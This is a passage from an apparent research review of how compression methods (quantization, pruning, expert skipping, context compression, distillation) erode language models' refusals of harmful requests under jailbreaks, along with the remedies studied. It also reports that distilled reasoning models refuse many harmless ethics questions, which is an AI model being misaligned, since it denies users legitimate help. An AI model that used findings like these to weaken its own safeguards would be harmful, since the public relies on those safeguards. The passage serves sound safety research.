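But other versions behaved normally despite weaker activity along the refusal direction. This activity fell by 0.61 in the MXFP4 version and by 0.66 in a version with random errors, but neither produced more harmful continuations. On jailbreaks with no forced opening, the standard 4-bit version's activity fell further, by 1.42, but its compliance did not change significantly. In Llama 3.2 3B, doubling the rounding error produced the largest drop in compliance with jailbreaks, yet activity fell by 0.33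 when lower compliance should have come with higher activity.

Across all the versions Kaya built, more activity along the direction was only loosely associated with less compliance, with a rank correlation of −0.54 in Llama (p = 0.047) and −0.44 in Qwen (p = 0.10). Weaker activity along this one direction is therefore at best a partial explanation. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, so other directions may matter, and a single average could hide damage to some of them.

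Later layers may matter too. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steering a model toward a compliant persona suppressed its refusals. Adding the refusal direction back in late layers or erasing the persona's contribution there restored them, but adding the direction at an earlier layer did not. So a refusal signal can be present in the middle of a model and have no effect on the answer. The experiment used steering rather than compression, so it shows only that compression could cause a similar failure.

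### Refusals lost without changing the weights

A model can stop refusing some requests even though its weights haven't changed since safety training. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) tested encoders that turn a text into a short list of vectors, which the chat model reads instead of the words. Developers normally use such encoders for long documents, but Nguyen and Lin compressed the user's whole request. The encoders had learned to preserve a text's meaning, but their training didn't reward them for preserving refusals.

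Refusal rates on 156 harmful requests fell in every model. With one type of encoder, Mistral 7B's rate fell from 62.8% to 10.9% and Llama 2 7B's from 97.4% to 85.9%. With another, Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 96.2% to 36.5%.

To see what had changed inside the first two models, Nguyen and Lin trained a simple classifier on activations from uncompressed requests to predict whether the model would refuse. They used the classifier's weights as the refusal direction. Harmful requests normally produced strong positive activity along this direction, but when the requests were compressed, the average activity was negative in both models. Llama 2 still refused 86% of the compressed harmful requests, so negative activity along this direction doesn't reliably mean that the model will comply. The classifier may work poorly on compressed requests because its training data included none.

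Nguyen and Lin then restored refusals by steering. They added a remark to each training prompt that it violated the model's safety guidelines, compressed the prompts with and without the remark, and averaged the difference, Δ. When the model received a new request, they changed each of its compressed vectors m to

m′ = m + α·p·Δ

where α sets the strength and p is a trained classifier's estimate that the vector contains harmful intent. At α = 2, Mistral's refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 20.4% to 81.2%, well above the 62.7% it had without compression. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero, but without the classifier they became common, especially in Llama 2.

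The classifier could work only because the compressed vectors still contained information about harm. The model could also still refuse when a remark prompted it to. But the classifier and the remark both came from outside the model. If steering marks a request as a violation only when a separate classifier has judged it harmful, the model no longer has to judge harm itself, so its refusal doesn't show that it still can.

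Quantizing the KV cache also leaves the weights unchanged, and it gives cleaner evidence. Xu and colleagues attribute many of the lost refusals to channels (the separate numbers in each stored vector) sharing a rounding step. Four bits allow 15 steps, so if the largest channel spans 150, each step is 10. A channel that matters for refusal but spans only 6 would lose almost all of its information.

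Giving each channel its own step prevents this, and having small groups of channels share a step is a version of the same remedy that takes fewer resources. In the best case, finer rounding recovered 97% of the lost refusals. It helped less in models where the channels important for refusal were among the largest. At the most sensitive layer, the rounding error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times as strong in one such model as in a model where finer rounding could restore refusals.

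Finer rounding adds neither a refusal direction nor a judgement about harm, so the recovered refusals must come from the model's own weights. This recovery is the best evidence that refusal can fail while everything needed for it survives. The finding doesn't directly apply to pruning or weight quantization, which change the weights themselves. Some losses also don't look like a weakened signal. At 2 bits, Yi 1.5 9B largely lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It answered 54.9% of the harmful requests it had previously refused and refused 85.2% of harmless ones, up from 2.0%.

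### Refusal spread across many components

If refusal depends on many parts of a model working together, compression could weaken it without destroying any one essential part. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in LLaVA 1.6 13B, which answers questions about images. They wrote 420 harmful inputs, each with a matching harmless one, and had another language model separate refusals from incoherent output.

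| Version | Genuine refusals (%) | Incoherent (%) | Complied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 |
| Wanda, 10% removed | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 |
| Wanda, 30% removed | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
| 4-bit | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 |

The original model's refusal rate is low partly because 150 of the inputs pair a harmful image with a neutral question, and the model usually describes the image. At up to 30% sparsity, the model complied with some inputs it had refused before. At 50%, refusals fell by 17 percentage points and compliance fell by about 5, while more than a fifth of the answers were incoherent. This looks more like a general breakdown than a fault specific to safety. A test that counted every refusal-like answer as a refusal would have missed much of the loss.

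Elluru and colleagues also searched for the components most involved in refusal. They used activation patching, which replaces a component's activations on one input with those saved from another. By swapping activations between harmless and harmful inputs, they measured how much each of 81 components affected the model's preference for refusing. They then pruned half the weights in the 30 highest-ranked components. Genuine refusals fell to 32.5%, almost exactly the 32.6% average they got from pruning ten random sets of 30 components.

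They conclude that refusal is distributed, but their comparison is less decisive than it looks. They only partly pruned the 30 components instead of deleting them. A random set of 30 out of 81 would also include about 11 of the "safety-critical" ones, which makes any difference between the two sets harder to detect. Still, if a few of these components were both essential to refusal and easily damaged by pruning, refusals should have fallen further. Patching finds components that carry the difference between harmful and harmless inputs, and these may not be the ones where pruning does the most damage.

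Elluru and colleagues studied two smaller models that answered questions about colour and size. They found that pruning kept most features but rotated many of them, while 4-bit quantization kept fewer features but left them closer to their original directions. This matches the contrast Chhabra and Khalili found between refusal directions in pruned and quantized models, although the features in Elluru and colleagues' study were unrelated to refusal.

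### Telling a revived refusal from an added one

Successful steering does not prove that safety training survived, because steering can also work in a model that never had any. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a refusal direction taken from a chat model can also steer the base model it was trained from. However, base models already refuse some harmful requests. In a comment under the blog post *base llms refuse too*, its author reports that Pythia 12B, trained only on general text, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were clumsy. Steering a base model may therefore amplify something it learned in pretraining.

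A more informative experiment would transplant activations from the original model into the compressed one. Researchers would choose requests that the original refuses and the compressed model answers, and run both models in the same program. At one layer, and at every token of the prompt, they would replace only the compressed model's activity along the refusal direction:

x′ = x_c + (r̂·x_o − r̂·x_c)·r̂

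Here x_c is the compressed model's activation, x_o is the original model's activation on the same request, and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. This restores exactly the original model's activity, unlike steering at an arbitrary strength.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures the effect of patching by the difference L between the logits of the most probable refusal token and the most probable compliance token. Adapted to this experiment, the share of the loss that the transplant recovers is

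recovery = (L_patched − L_compressed) / (L_original − L_compressed)

A value near 1 would mean that the compressed model can still refuse normally, but that the signal reaching its later layers is too weak. If the value is near 0, the researchers would transplant the layer's entire activation. If that restores refusal, compression must have damaged something else before that layer. If it doesn't, the later layers no longer respond to a normal refusal signal.

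Two controls would help show whether the transplant revives the compressed model's own ability to refuse or adds refusal from outside. The first is to repeat the transplant on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where it should not cause refusals. The second is to transplant the chat model's activity into a compressed copy of the base model. If that copy refuses as readily as the compressed chat model does, the chat model's recovery is no evidence that safety training survived in its later layers.

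The result could also depend on the type of intervention. *CircuitKIT* (2026) found that patching the activations of a refusal circuit recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but the same circuit favoured compliance when the rest of the model was disabled. A circuit can carry the refusal signal and still need the rest of the model to produce a refusal. Researchers should therefore also run the transplant in reverse, copying the compressed model's activations into the original to see whether the original stops refusing.

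## Whether label-free scores miss what safety depends on

A compressed model may refuse less because the selection rule kept the wrong weights, or because too little of the model is left. The earlier example illustrates the first cause, since Wanda removes weight A when the calibration text contains few harmful requests. But weight A is hypothetical, and real models may contain few weights like it.

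### What an average can hide

In *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide*, Andrew Zhang proves that some mistakes of this kind are unavoidable. In the earlier example, removing the first weight does damage of 4, 0, 0 and 0 to the four groups, and removing the second does 1, 1, 1 and 1. Any rule based only on the average must rate the two weights equally. If the rule removes the second weight, it makes the right choice for protecting the worst-hit group. But if the two patterns of damage are swapped, the averages are still equal, so the rule again removes the second weight, and one group suffers four times as much damage as necessary. A rule that removes the first weight instead fails in the original case. No formula based only on the average can fix this, because the average doesn't show how the damage is spread across groups.

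The same reasoning limits how much an average can hide. Damage is never negative, so with G groups of equal size the total is G times the average, and at the extreme a single group suffers all of it:

average damage ≤ damage to the worst-hit group ≤ G × average damage

Zhang shows that the upper limit is exact. It holds for whole sets of weights and for errors that account for correlations between inputs, such as SparseGPT's. If the developer knows that removing any single weight damages no group by more than c times the average damage from removing that weight, then c replaces G.

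Harmful requests probably make up less than a quarter of the calibration text. If their share is p, the average damage on those requests can be up to 1/p times the average over the whole text, or 100 times for a share of 1%. If the text contains none, the average sets no limit on the damage. These are worst cases, and the theory doesn't establish how often real models come close to them.

Measuring the damage to each group of inputs separately helps, but choosing which weights to remove is still hard. Suppose a developer has to remove two of three weights, P, Q and R. Removing P or Q damages only the model's handling of harmful requests, by 2 each, and removing R damages only its handling of ordinary text, by 3. If the developer ranks the weights by the worst damage each one causes, they will remove P and Q, and the damage on harmful requests will add up to 4. Removing P and R instead would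 keep the damage to every group at 3 or less.

The effect of an error also depends on later layers. Two ways of pruning a layer may cause errors of equal size, one along a direction that later layers amplify, such as the refusal direction, and the other along a direction that has little effect on them. Zhang proves that a score based only on the layer's weights and inputs can't distinguish the two.

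### Predicting the damage to groups of texts

Zhang tested how well such scores work on 32 pruned versions of the Llama 3.2 3B chat model. The versions differed in pruning method (Wanda or SparseGPT), sparsity (four levels) and calibration text (general web text, Haskell code, obscure facts or text from a dataset labelled for safety).

For each version, Zhang summed w²·n², the damage formula given earlier, over all removed weights, once for each of the four groups. The largest of the four totals was the score. It ranked the versions almost in order of actual damage, measured as the largest relative rise in perplexity in any group, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

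Much of this agreement probably comes from sparsity, since any reasonable score rises as a method removes more weights. But developers usually have to choose among versions of the same size. Among SparseGPT versions with equal sparsity, the correlation was only 0.4 at each of the four sparsity levels. Each level had just four versions, and 9 of the 24 ways to order four versions give a correlation of at least 0.4, so this result can't show whether the score helps developers choose.

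SparseGPT adjusts the weights that remain after pruning, but these adjustments improved the outcome in only 7 of 16 matched comparisons. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which adjusting the weights to suit the calibration text increased the error on other text.

The choice of calibration text made a clearer difference. Dividing it equally among the four groups, rather than using web text alone, reduced the damage to the worst-hit group by 21.7% under Wanda and 31.5% under SparseGPT. The reduction was 29.8% in a similar test on Mistral 7B. So a score calibrated on web text missed something that at least one of these groups depended on. But pruning early layers less and later layers more, which requires no labels, also helped. At 60% sparsity, it reduced the worst group's damage by 12.6% to 20.9% in three models, compared with pruning all layers equally.

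A score can be consistent and still lead to a bad choice. Zhang built another score from gradients, measured for each group in the original model and at the halfway point between that model and the pruned one. The score gave similar rankings on two halves of the data (correlation 0.91) and predicted improvements of about 16% over two alternatives, but the model chosen with it was 6.0% worse than one alternative and 7.7% worse than the other.

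The experts in a mixture-of-experts model show more directly what pooling hides. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, and its router used them almost equally when Zhang pooled all the texts. Yet 253 of the 1,024 experts received more than 1.5 times their average weight across groups when the router processed one group of texts. With four groups, the ratio could be as high as 4, so the concentration is real but usually well below the maximum.

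Zhang then removed a quarter of OLMoE's experts in four rounds. In each round, Zhang used several standard scores to produce candidate pruned models and picked one by comparing its predictions with the original model's. When Zhang picked the candidate with the lowest average divergence, the final divergence in the worst-hit group was 0.39, compared with 0.46 for the best score computed only once. When Zhang instead picked the candidate that was best for the worst-hit group in each round, it was 0.52. These greedy choices had left the groups almost tied, and on new text the damage to rare knowledge grew enough to make it the worst-hit group. Using information about groups one step at a time can therefore make the result worse.

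None of these experiments measured refusals. The score predicted damage to the worst-affected group, which was not necessarily the safety group. Even for the safety group, damage was measured by perplexity, which can stay low in a model that fulfils harmful requests. Zhang says the results do not establish safety. The closest test of safety used a pruned Qwen model, and sparing the early layers from pruning slightly increased the model's preference for the safer of two answers.

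### Separate weights for safety and general use

The weights that matter for this question are those that safety depends on much more than general ability does. Wei and colleagues found some evidence of such weights in Llama 2 chat models. The overlap between the weights ranked highest for safety and those ranked highest for general use varied by layer and was smaller in the MLPs than in the attention modules. MLPs hold about two-thirds of the weights in such a model, so a score calibrated on ordinary text could underrate many of the weights that safety depends on.

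However, the weights that ranked highest for safety were also important for general ability, and models without them could no longer do ordinary tasks well. A score based on ordinary text would probably protect these shared weights. If it didn't, the developer would see the model's quality drop.

The weights at risk are the roughly 3% that rank high for safety but not for general use. A method that removes half the weights takes the half ranked lowest for general use, but a weight can fall outside the top ranks without being in that half. Wei and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how many of the safety weights rank that low. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B kept its safety score after Wanda removed half its weights, which would be surprising if those had included most of the weights needed for refusal. However, the model's loss of reasoning ability may have inflated that score.

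Chhabra and Khalili's results are closer to a direct test, because the two versions of Llama 2 they pruned with Wanda differed only in the calibration text. Calibrating on harmful requests and refusals preserved more resistance to attacks than calibrating on ordinary text, but made no difference when harmful requests were made plainly, without an attack. Ordinary calibration seems to have missed something that helps the model resist attacks, but preserved its more basic ability to refuse.

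According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), later work supports the view that safety depends on a small share of a model's neurons. The paper proposes training that spreads safety across more of them. Other evidence suggests that safety is already spread out in some models. When Li and colleagues reran the search methods with different requests, they found different regions. Elluru and colleagues found that pruning the components most involved in refusal harmed it no more than pruning random ones. If many weights each contribute a little to refusal, a label-free score could miss some of them without weakening refusal much.

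A score may also miss safety weights because they are small. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) tested magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. At 20% sparsity, it reported a 7% erosion of refusals for both Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 14% for Llama 3.2 1B, and concluded that refusal relies heavily on small weights. The losses fit that explanation, but they could also have come from the general damage that magnitude pruning does.

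### Directions that are rarely active

Features offer another way to look for what a label-free score neglects. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, rewrite the average layer error as a sum over directions in the layer's inputs:

ε² = Σ_i λ_i · ‖ΔW·v_i‖²

Here v_i is a direction, λ_i is the mean squared input along it, and ΔW is the change that pruning makes to the weights. An error along a direction contributes to the score in proportion to λ_i. If a direction is active almost only on harmful requests, its λ_i is tiny on ordinary text, so pruning can distort it with almost no effect on the score. Weight A is the special case where the direction is a single input.

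Gupte and colleagues pruned four models and found that existing SAEs worked worst after magnitude pruning, which ignores λ_i. The middle layers were the most sensitive. That could matter for refusal, because Chhabra and Khalili found Llama 2's refusal direction at layer 14 of 32. Gupte and colleagues also warn that the average quality score can be 0.99 even when 5% of features behave wrongly. However, they tested general features and chose none for its role in safety.

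SAEs raise a similar problem because they also discard information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two SAEs with equal average error can preserve different information. In an artificial dataset, specifying which information the SAE should protect reduced that information's distortion by 25% without increasing overall error. A compression method might likewise protect safety with little loss of quality, but an experiment on SAEs can't establish that.

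### Rare features that survive pruning

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* that rare features survived pruning better than common ones, although the theory might lead one to expect the opposite. They trained one SAE on each original model and another on its pruned version. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They sorted the original features into five groups by how often they were active.

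| Model | Pruning | Perplexity, before → after | Rarest fifth surviving (%) | Most frequent fifth surviving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 64.2 → 333 | 76.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 64.2 → 822 | 85.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 410 → 489 | 86.7 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3 | 22.9 |

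In 11 of 17 conditions, feature survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features share their weights with many others, so they are damaged whenever pruning removes any of those weights, while rare features rely on more specialized weights. If refusal features behave like other rare features, ordinary pruning should mostly leave them intact.

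This measure of survival has a serious problem. When the researchers trained two SAEs on the same unpruned model from different random starting points, fewer than 4% of the features matched. Yet features of the original and pruned models often matched at rates of 50% to 80%, probably because the SAEs trained on those two models had the same starting point. Training adjusts a feature mainly when it is active, so a rare feature may stay close to where it started in both SAEs. It would then count as a survivor even if pruning had destroyed what it represented. Repeating the comparison with different starting points wouldn't help, because so few features match even without pruning. Applying one fixed SAE to both models avoids the problem.

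Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features matter more to a model's output. They switched off one feature at a time and measured how much the output changed. The 100 best-preserved features and the 100 worst-preserved had almost the same effect, with average changes of 0.695 and 0.696 in Gemma 3. They conclude that survival doesn't predict importance, but the experiment provides little evidence either way. Their procedure also replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which probably caused most of the change whichever feature was off.

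Their test of existing SAEs is better evidence that activations can look almost normal on average in a model that no longer works. Pruning half of Gemma 3's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity from 64 to about 34,000, but a published SAE still left only 2.4% of the variation in the model's activations unexplained, up from 1.1%.

### Weak features that rounding blurs

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Evan Duan applied the fixed-SAE method described earlier to quantized models. A feature counted as intact if its activity in the original and quantized models correlated above 0.9, as degraded if the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.9, and as damaged if it was below 0.5. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B with round-to-nearest quantization.

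| Bits | Change in perplexity (%) | Intact (%) | Degraded (%) | Damaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6 | 99.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 7 | −5.6 | 81.3 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| 6 | +4.0 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 0.0 |
| 5 | +17.7 | 27.7 | 66.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 | +46.1 | 12.4 | 32.9 | 54.7 |

When Duan rounded Gemma to 7 bits, its perplexity improved, but 18.7% of the features degraded. The improvement is hard to trust because the unrounded model's perplexity was so high: 458, or 46 with more context. Borobia and colleagues measured 17.7 for Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, on the same collection of text. Something about Duan's setup may have made Gemma perform unusually badly, and slight rounding may have happened to offset it. The finding that features degraded does not depend on this explanation.

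The best single predictor of whether a feature survived was its peak, meaning its strongest activity anywhere in the sample. At 6 bits, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak activity stayed intact in Gemma, but only 5% of those in the bottom quarter did. In Pythia 70M, a much smaller model, the figures were 96% and 13%. Duan argues that rounding adds a roughly similar amount of noise to every feature, so weak signals are lost in it. Rarer features were no more fragile than others. This agrees with Borobia and colleagues' finding and avoids the problem of matching two SAEs.

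Duan also pruned each model by magnitude until its perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit version. Pruning and rounding harmed largely the same features, and the rank correlation between the damage from each was 0.98 in both models. Neither method used calibration data. If calibrated methods also harm these features, the features are fragile and changing the selection rule will do little to protect them.

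These two studies can't show whether refusal survives, because neither tested safety-related features or measured refusals, and the models appear to have only been pretrained. Borobia and colleagues mention safety only when they recommend checking how often safety-relevant features are active, since rarely active features are more likely to survive.

Duan's selection of features would leave out most of those involved in refusal. It included only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which were 7,144 of the Gemma SAE's 16,384. A feature that responds to harmful requests would rarely reach that threshold in ordinary text. Its measured peak activation could also be misleadingly low, because the sample might contain nothing that activates it strongly.

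If the pattern extends to refusal, a blatantly harmful request should activate refusal features strongly enough to withstand the noise, while a borderline or disguised one may not. That would fit the difference between plain requests and attacks in Chhabra and Khalili's results. But many 4-bit chat models still refuse almost as often as before compression, even though Duan's 4-bit model kept only 12.4% of its features intact. Common 4-bit formats distort a model less than the one Duan used, but even so, refusal probably doesn't require each feature to keep a correlation of 0.9.

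### Refusals lost by running fewer experts

A label-free rule can weaken refusal even when its scores take harmful requests into account. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router scores the experts for each token, including those in a harmful request. Developers can make the model faster by running fewer of the top-scoring experts than usual, often by changing one line of settings and leaving all the weights in place. An earlier study of twelve models recommended running about two-thirds of the usual number because accuracy hardly falls.

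*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on refusal by giving nine models 472 harmful requests, both plainly and inside jailbreaks, and having a classifier label the answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers for the seven models in the main test, using a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers. The last column shows which models rescale the chosen experts' weights so that they always add up to the same total.

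| Model | Experts per token | Harmful answers, before → after (%) | Rescales weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | 46.6 → 65.0 | No |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | 24.2 → 33.7 | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | 43.6 → 50.2 | No |
| Ling-lite 1.5 | 6 → 4 | 41.7 → 42.5 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 → 3 | 6.6 → 6.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 → 6 | 10.0 → 5.8 | Yes |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | 86.9 → 81.6 | Yes |

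The first three models became significantly less safe, while their scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points. Human raters who counted only clearly harmful answers found a somewhat smaller rise in such answers for Qwen1.5-MoE (13.6 points) and no significant rise for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Without a jailbreak, the three models' rates of harmful answers changed by at most 3.4 points. A general loss of ability doesn't explain the result, because a 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy but gave fewer harmful answers.

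The table suggests that in two of the three models, refusals were lost mainly because the experts' total output was weaker, and less because the router undervalued experts that refusal needs. Dropping an expert lowers the total weight of the experts' output unless the model rescales it. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues separated this effect from the choice of experts. When they kept every expert but reduced the total weight by the same amount, harmful answers still rose in all three models. When they dropped the experts but restored the total weight, harmful answers rose only in Qwen1.5-MoE.

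Of the 101 answers that turned harmful in Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 already differed from the original answer at the first token. Running fewer experts had shifted the model's activations at the end of the prompt along the refusal direction, toward values typical of harmless requests. In a version of the transplant experiment proposed earlier, the researchers restored the original position along that direction, which removed 97% of the first-token increase in harmful answers in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE. Random directions had no such effect. Imposing the shift on the original models reproduced 100% and 75% of the increase, respectively. This is strong evidence that a weakened refusal signal caused most of the loss of safety in these two models.

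The selection rule still affected how often the models gave harmful answers. Threshold skipping drops any expert whose weight is too small compared with the top expert's. Top-p routing adds experts until their combined weight reaches a set level. At about the same average number of experts per generated token, threshold skipping caused no significant rise in harmful answers in any of the three models, while top-p routing raised them by 8.9 to 30.1 points. Neither rule uses information about safety, but threshold skipping happened to keep more experts at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer.

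Two other published rules also weakened refusal. LExI uses random artificial inputs to set the number of experts for each layer, and it raised OLMoE's share of harmful answers from 15.6% to 46.4%. ACE decides which experts to skip for each token, using a threshold set on Wikipedia text. When it skipped about half the experts, the share of harmful answers rose by 21.0 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 12.9 in OLMoE.

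The researchers' remedy, SafeStart, runs every expert for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to the smaller number. It reduced the changes in the three affected models to between −0.6 and +1.3 points and kept at least 85% of the speed gain when the model answered 8 or 32 requests at once. On 889 new requests, running fewer experts throughout raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.8 to 21.4 points, while with SafeStart the rise was 0.6 to 2.6 points.

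SafeStart doesn't use safety labels either, only a token's position. Its designers needed refusal tests to find which positions matter, but applying the rule doesn't require recognizing harmful requests. The rule fails when refusal depends on later tokens. Under a jailbreak that dictates the opening words of the answer, Ling-lite's rate of harmful answers rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart, compared with 6.8 points when the model ran fewer experts throughout. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, one of two models added later, the first token didn't account for the loss of safety.

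### An experiment that could settle it

Answering this question for pruning requires an experiment that changes which weights are kept but not how many. Researchers would start with a safety-trained model that refuses less after being pruned with a label-free score. Using one set of harmful requests, they would find which of the removed weights had contributed most to refusing. They would then restore those weights and remove an equal number of the lowest-scoring weights that pruning had kept, so that sparsity stays the same.

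As a control, they would make the same exchange with removed weights chosen at random from those with similar label-free scores. They would then test both versions on new harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them. If only the first version regains its refusals, without refusing more harmless requests, the score missed weights that safety depends on. If both regain them equally, the particular weights don't matter. If neither does, the loss of refusals may come from the overall amount removed or, with SparseGPT, from the adjustments to the surviving weights.

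Answering Zhang's question about choosing among models of equal size would take more models than Zhang had. With about 30 models at the same sparsity, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between a score and the actual loss of refusals. Zhang had four models at each sparsity level and measured perplexity.

Researchers need to repeat the feature studies on chat models, using a fixed SAE and the refusal features found with Yeo and colleagues' method. They would have to measure those features on harmful requests, where they are active, and compare them with other features of similar frequency and peak activity. If the refusal features degrade no more than the matched features, label-free compression does not especially harm them. If they degrade more, restoring their original activity in the compressed model would show whether the damage stops it from refusing.

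## Whether distillation removes safety or fails to pass it on

Safety can be lost or fail to transfer during distillation in three ways. The training texts may never show the teacher refusing. Training on them may overwrite refusals the student had already learned. Or the student may be too small to copy the teacher's refusals along with everything else. Distillation does not use an importance score to choose which weights to remove, so removing the wrong weights is not one of the risks.

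Whether distillation removes safety or fails to pass it on depends on where the student's weights come from. A student that starts from random weights, or from a model that has only been pretrained, has little safety training to lose, but it may fail to learn safe behavior from the teacher. A student that is already a chat model can lose its existing safety training. A student made by pruning the teacher inherits the teacher's safety training, but the pruning damages it before distillation begins.

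### Safety missing from the training texts

Von Rad and colleagues tested three distilled models, all of which began as pruned versions of their teachers. NVIDIA's Minitron-Depth has half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, while Minitron-Width keeps the layers but makes them narrower. Low-Rank Clone shrinks Qwen 2.5 7B by 43%, using a softer kind of pruning that condenses the teacher's weights instead of cutting parts out. The table gives each student's scores as a percentage of the original model's.

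| Student | Knowledge | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-Depth | 92.3 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| Minitron-Width | 95.1 | 44.7 | 84.2 |
| Low-Rank Clone | 91.9 | 91.1 | 71.9 |

In both model families, a distilled model had the lowest safety score of any compressed version. The Minitron models also lost more than half of their instruction-following score, so they may have lost their chat training in general. Low-Rank Clone still followed instructions well, which makes its loss look more specific to safety. But the comparison doesn't include models pruned in the same way but not distilled, so it can't show whether pruning reduced safety or retraining failed to restore it.

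Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues measured the two steps separately in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026). They pruned four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters by removing the layers that changed their inputs least. Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B each lost two of 16 layers, SmolLM2 1.7B lost four of 24, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost seven of 28. The models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

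The researchers then retrained each pruned model on answers the original model had written, which is a simple form of distillation. The examples came from six pools, one of which mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. When trained on equal shares of all six, Qwen recovered its refusals, but also its main fault of refusing harmless prompts. The original had refused 51% of them, and the retrained model refused 59%.

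Dhoka and colleagues also tried a planner that used short trial runs to decide how to divide the training budget for the greatest total recovery. For Qwen, it allocated none of the budget to the safety pool. The resulting model refused 50% of unsafe prompts, down from 97% for the original, and 6% of harmless prompts, down from 51%. The average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered barely changed, from (97 + 49)/2 = 73 to (50 + 94)/2 = 72, so by that measure the model had recovered almost completely. Von Rad and colleagues' safety score also combines refusals of unsafe and harmless prompts, so it could hide a similar shift.

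This is good evidence that the retraining texts determine how much refusal comes back, at least in small models and for plainly worded prompts. The researchers counted refusals by matching phrases, and a manual check matched 92% of the counts.

Reasoning models seem to be a more dramatic case. Developers often make them by training a smaller model on a stronger model's step-by-step solutions. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared such models with ordinary chat models in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*. The share of harmful prompts that did not draw a harmful answer was 80% for the chat models and 20% for the reasoning models.

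Kini and colleagues compare one of the distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with the chat model Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. But DeepSeek built it from a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was pretrained for mathematics. The distilled model therefore never had the chat model's safety training, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation removed anything. Its low safety is better described as a failure to pass safety on.

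Other behaviour improved in some ways and worsened in others. When prompts included examples of protecting private data, the distilled models leaked it 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the chat models. They also refused 32.0% of harmless questions about ethics, up from 0.5%. The distilled models had evidently learned some caution, but not when it was appropriate. Distillation raised the toxicity of answers to neutral prompts only from 17.7% to 20.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 31.4% and fine-tuning on reasoning examples to 41.9%.

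### Refusals overwritten in a student that had them

When the student is already a safe chat model, training on harmless data can undo some of its refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into three small chat models from the same families. They used about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, trained only a small adapter, and gave equal weight to the teacher's probabilities and the reference answers.

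They varied whether the training examples used the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. They then tested every student with the template, as deployed models normally run. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The last column is for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without a teacher.

| Student | Before (%) | Distilled without template (%) | Distilled with template (%) | Fine-tuned with template (%) |
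|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, Gemma's rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after distillation with the template and to 53.2% after fine-tuning with it. The teacher's probabilities therefore seem to cause some of the damage in Llama but very little in Qwen. Much of the harm comes from further training on examples where the right response is always to answer.

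Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the template matters because safety training also used it, so its markers help trigger refusals, and thousands of harmless examples in the same format weaken that link. They blame the student's template more than the teacher's, but their results for mixed formats don't clearly support this. Llama's rate on HarmBench was 13.4% when only the student used the template and 11.4% when only the teacher did, both close to the original 12.2%. The large losses came when the two formats matched. Mismatched formats may have made the student learn less from the teacher.

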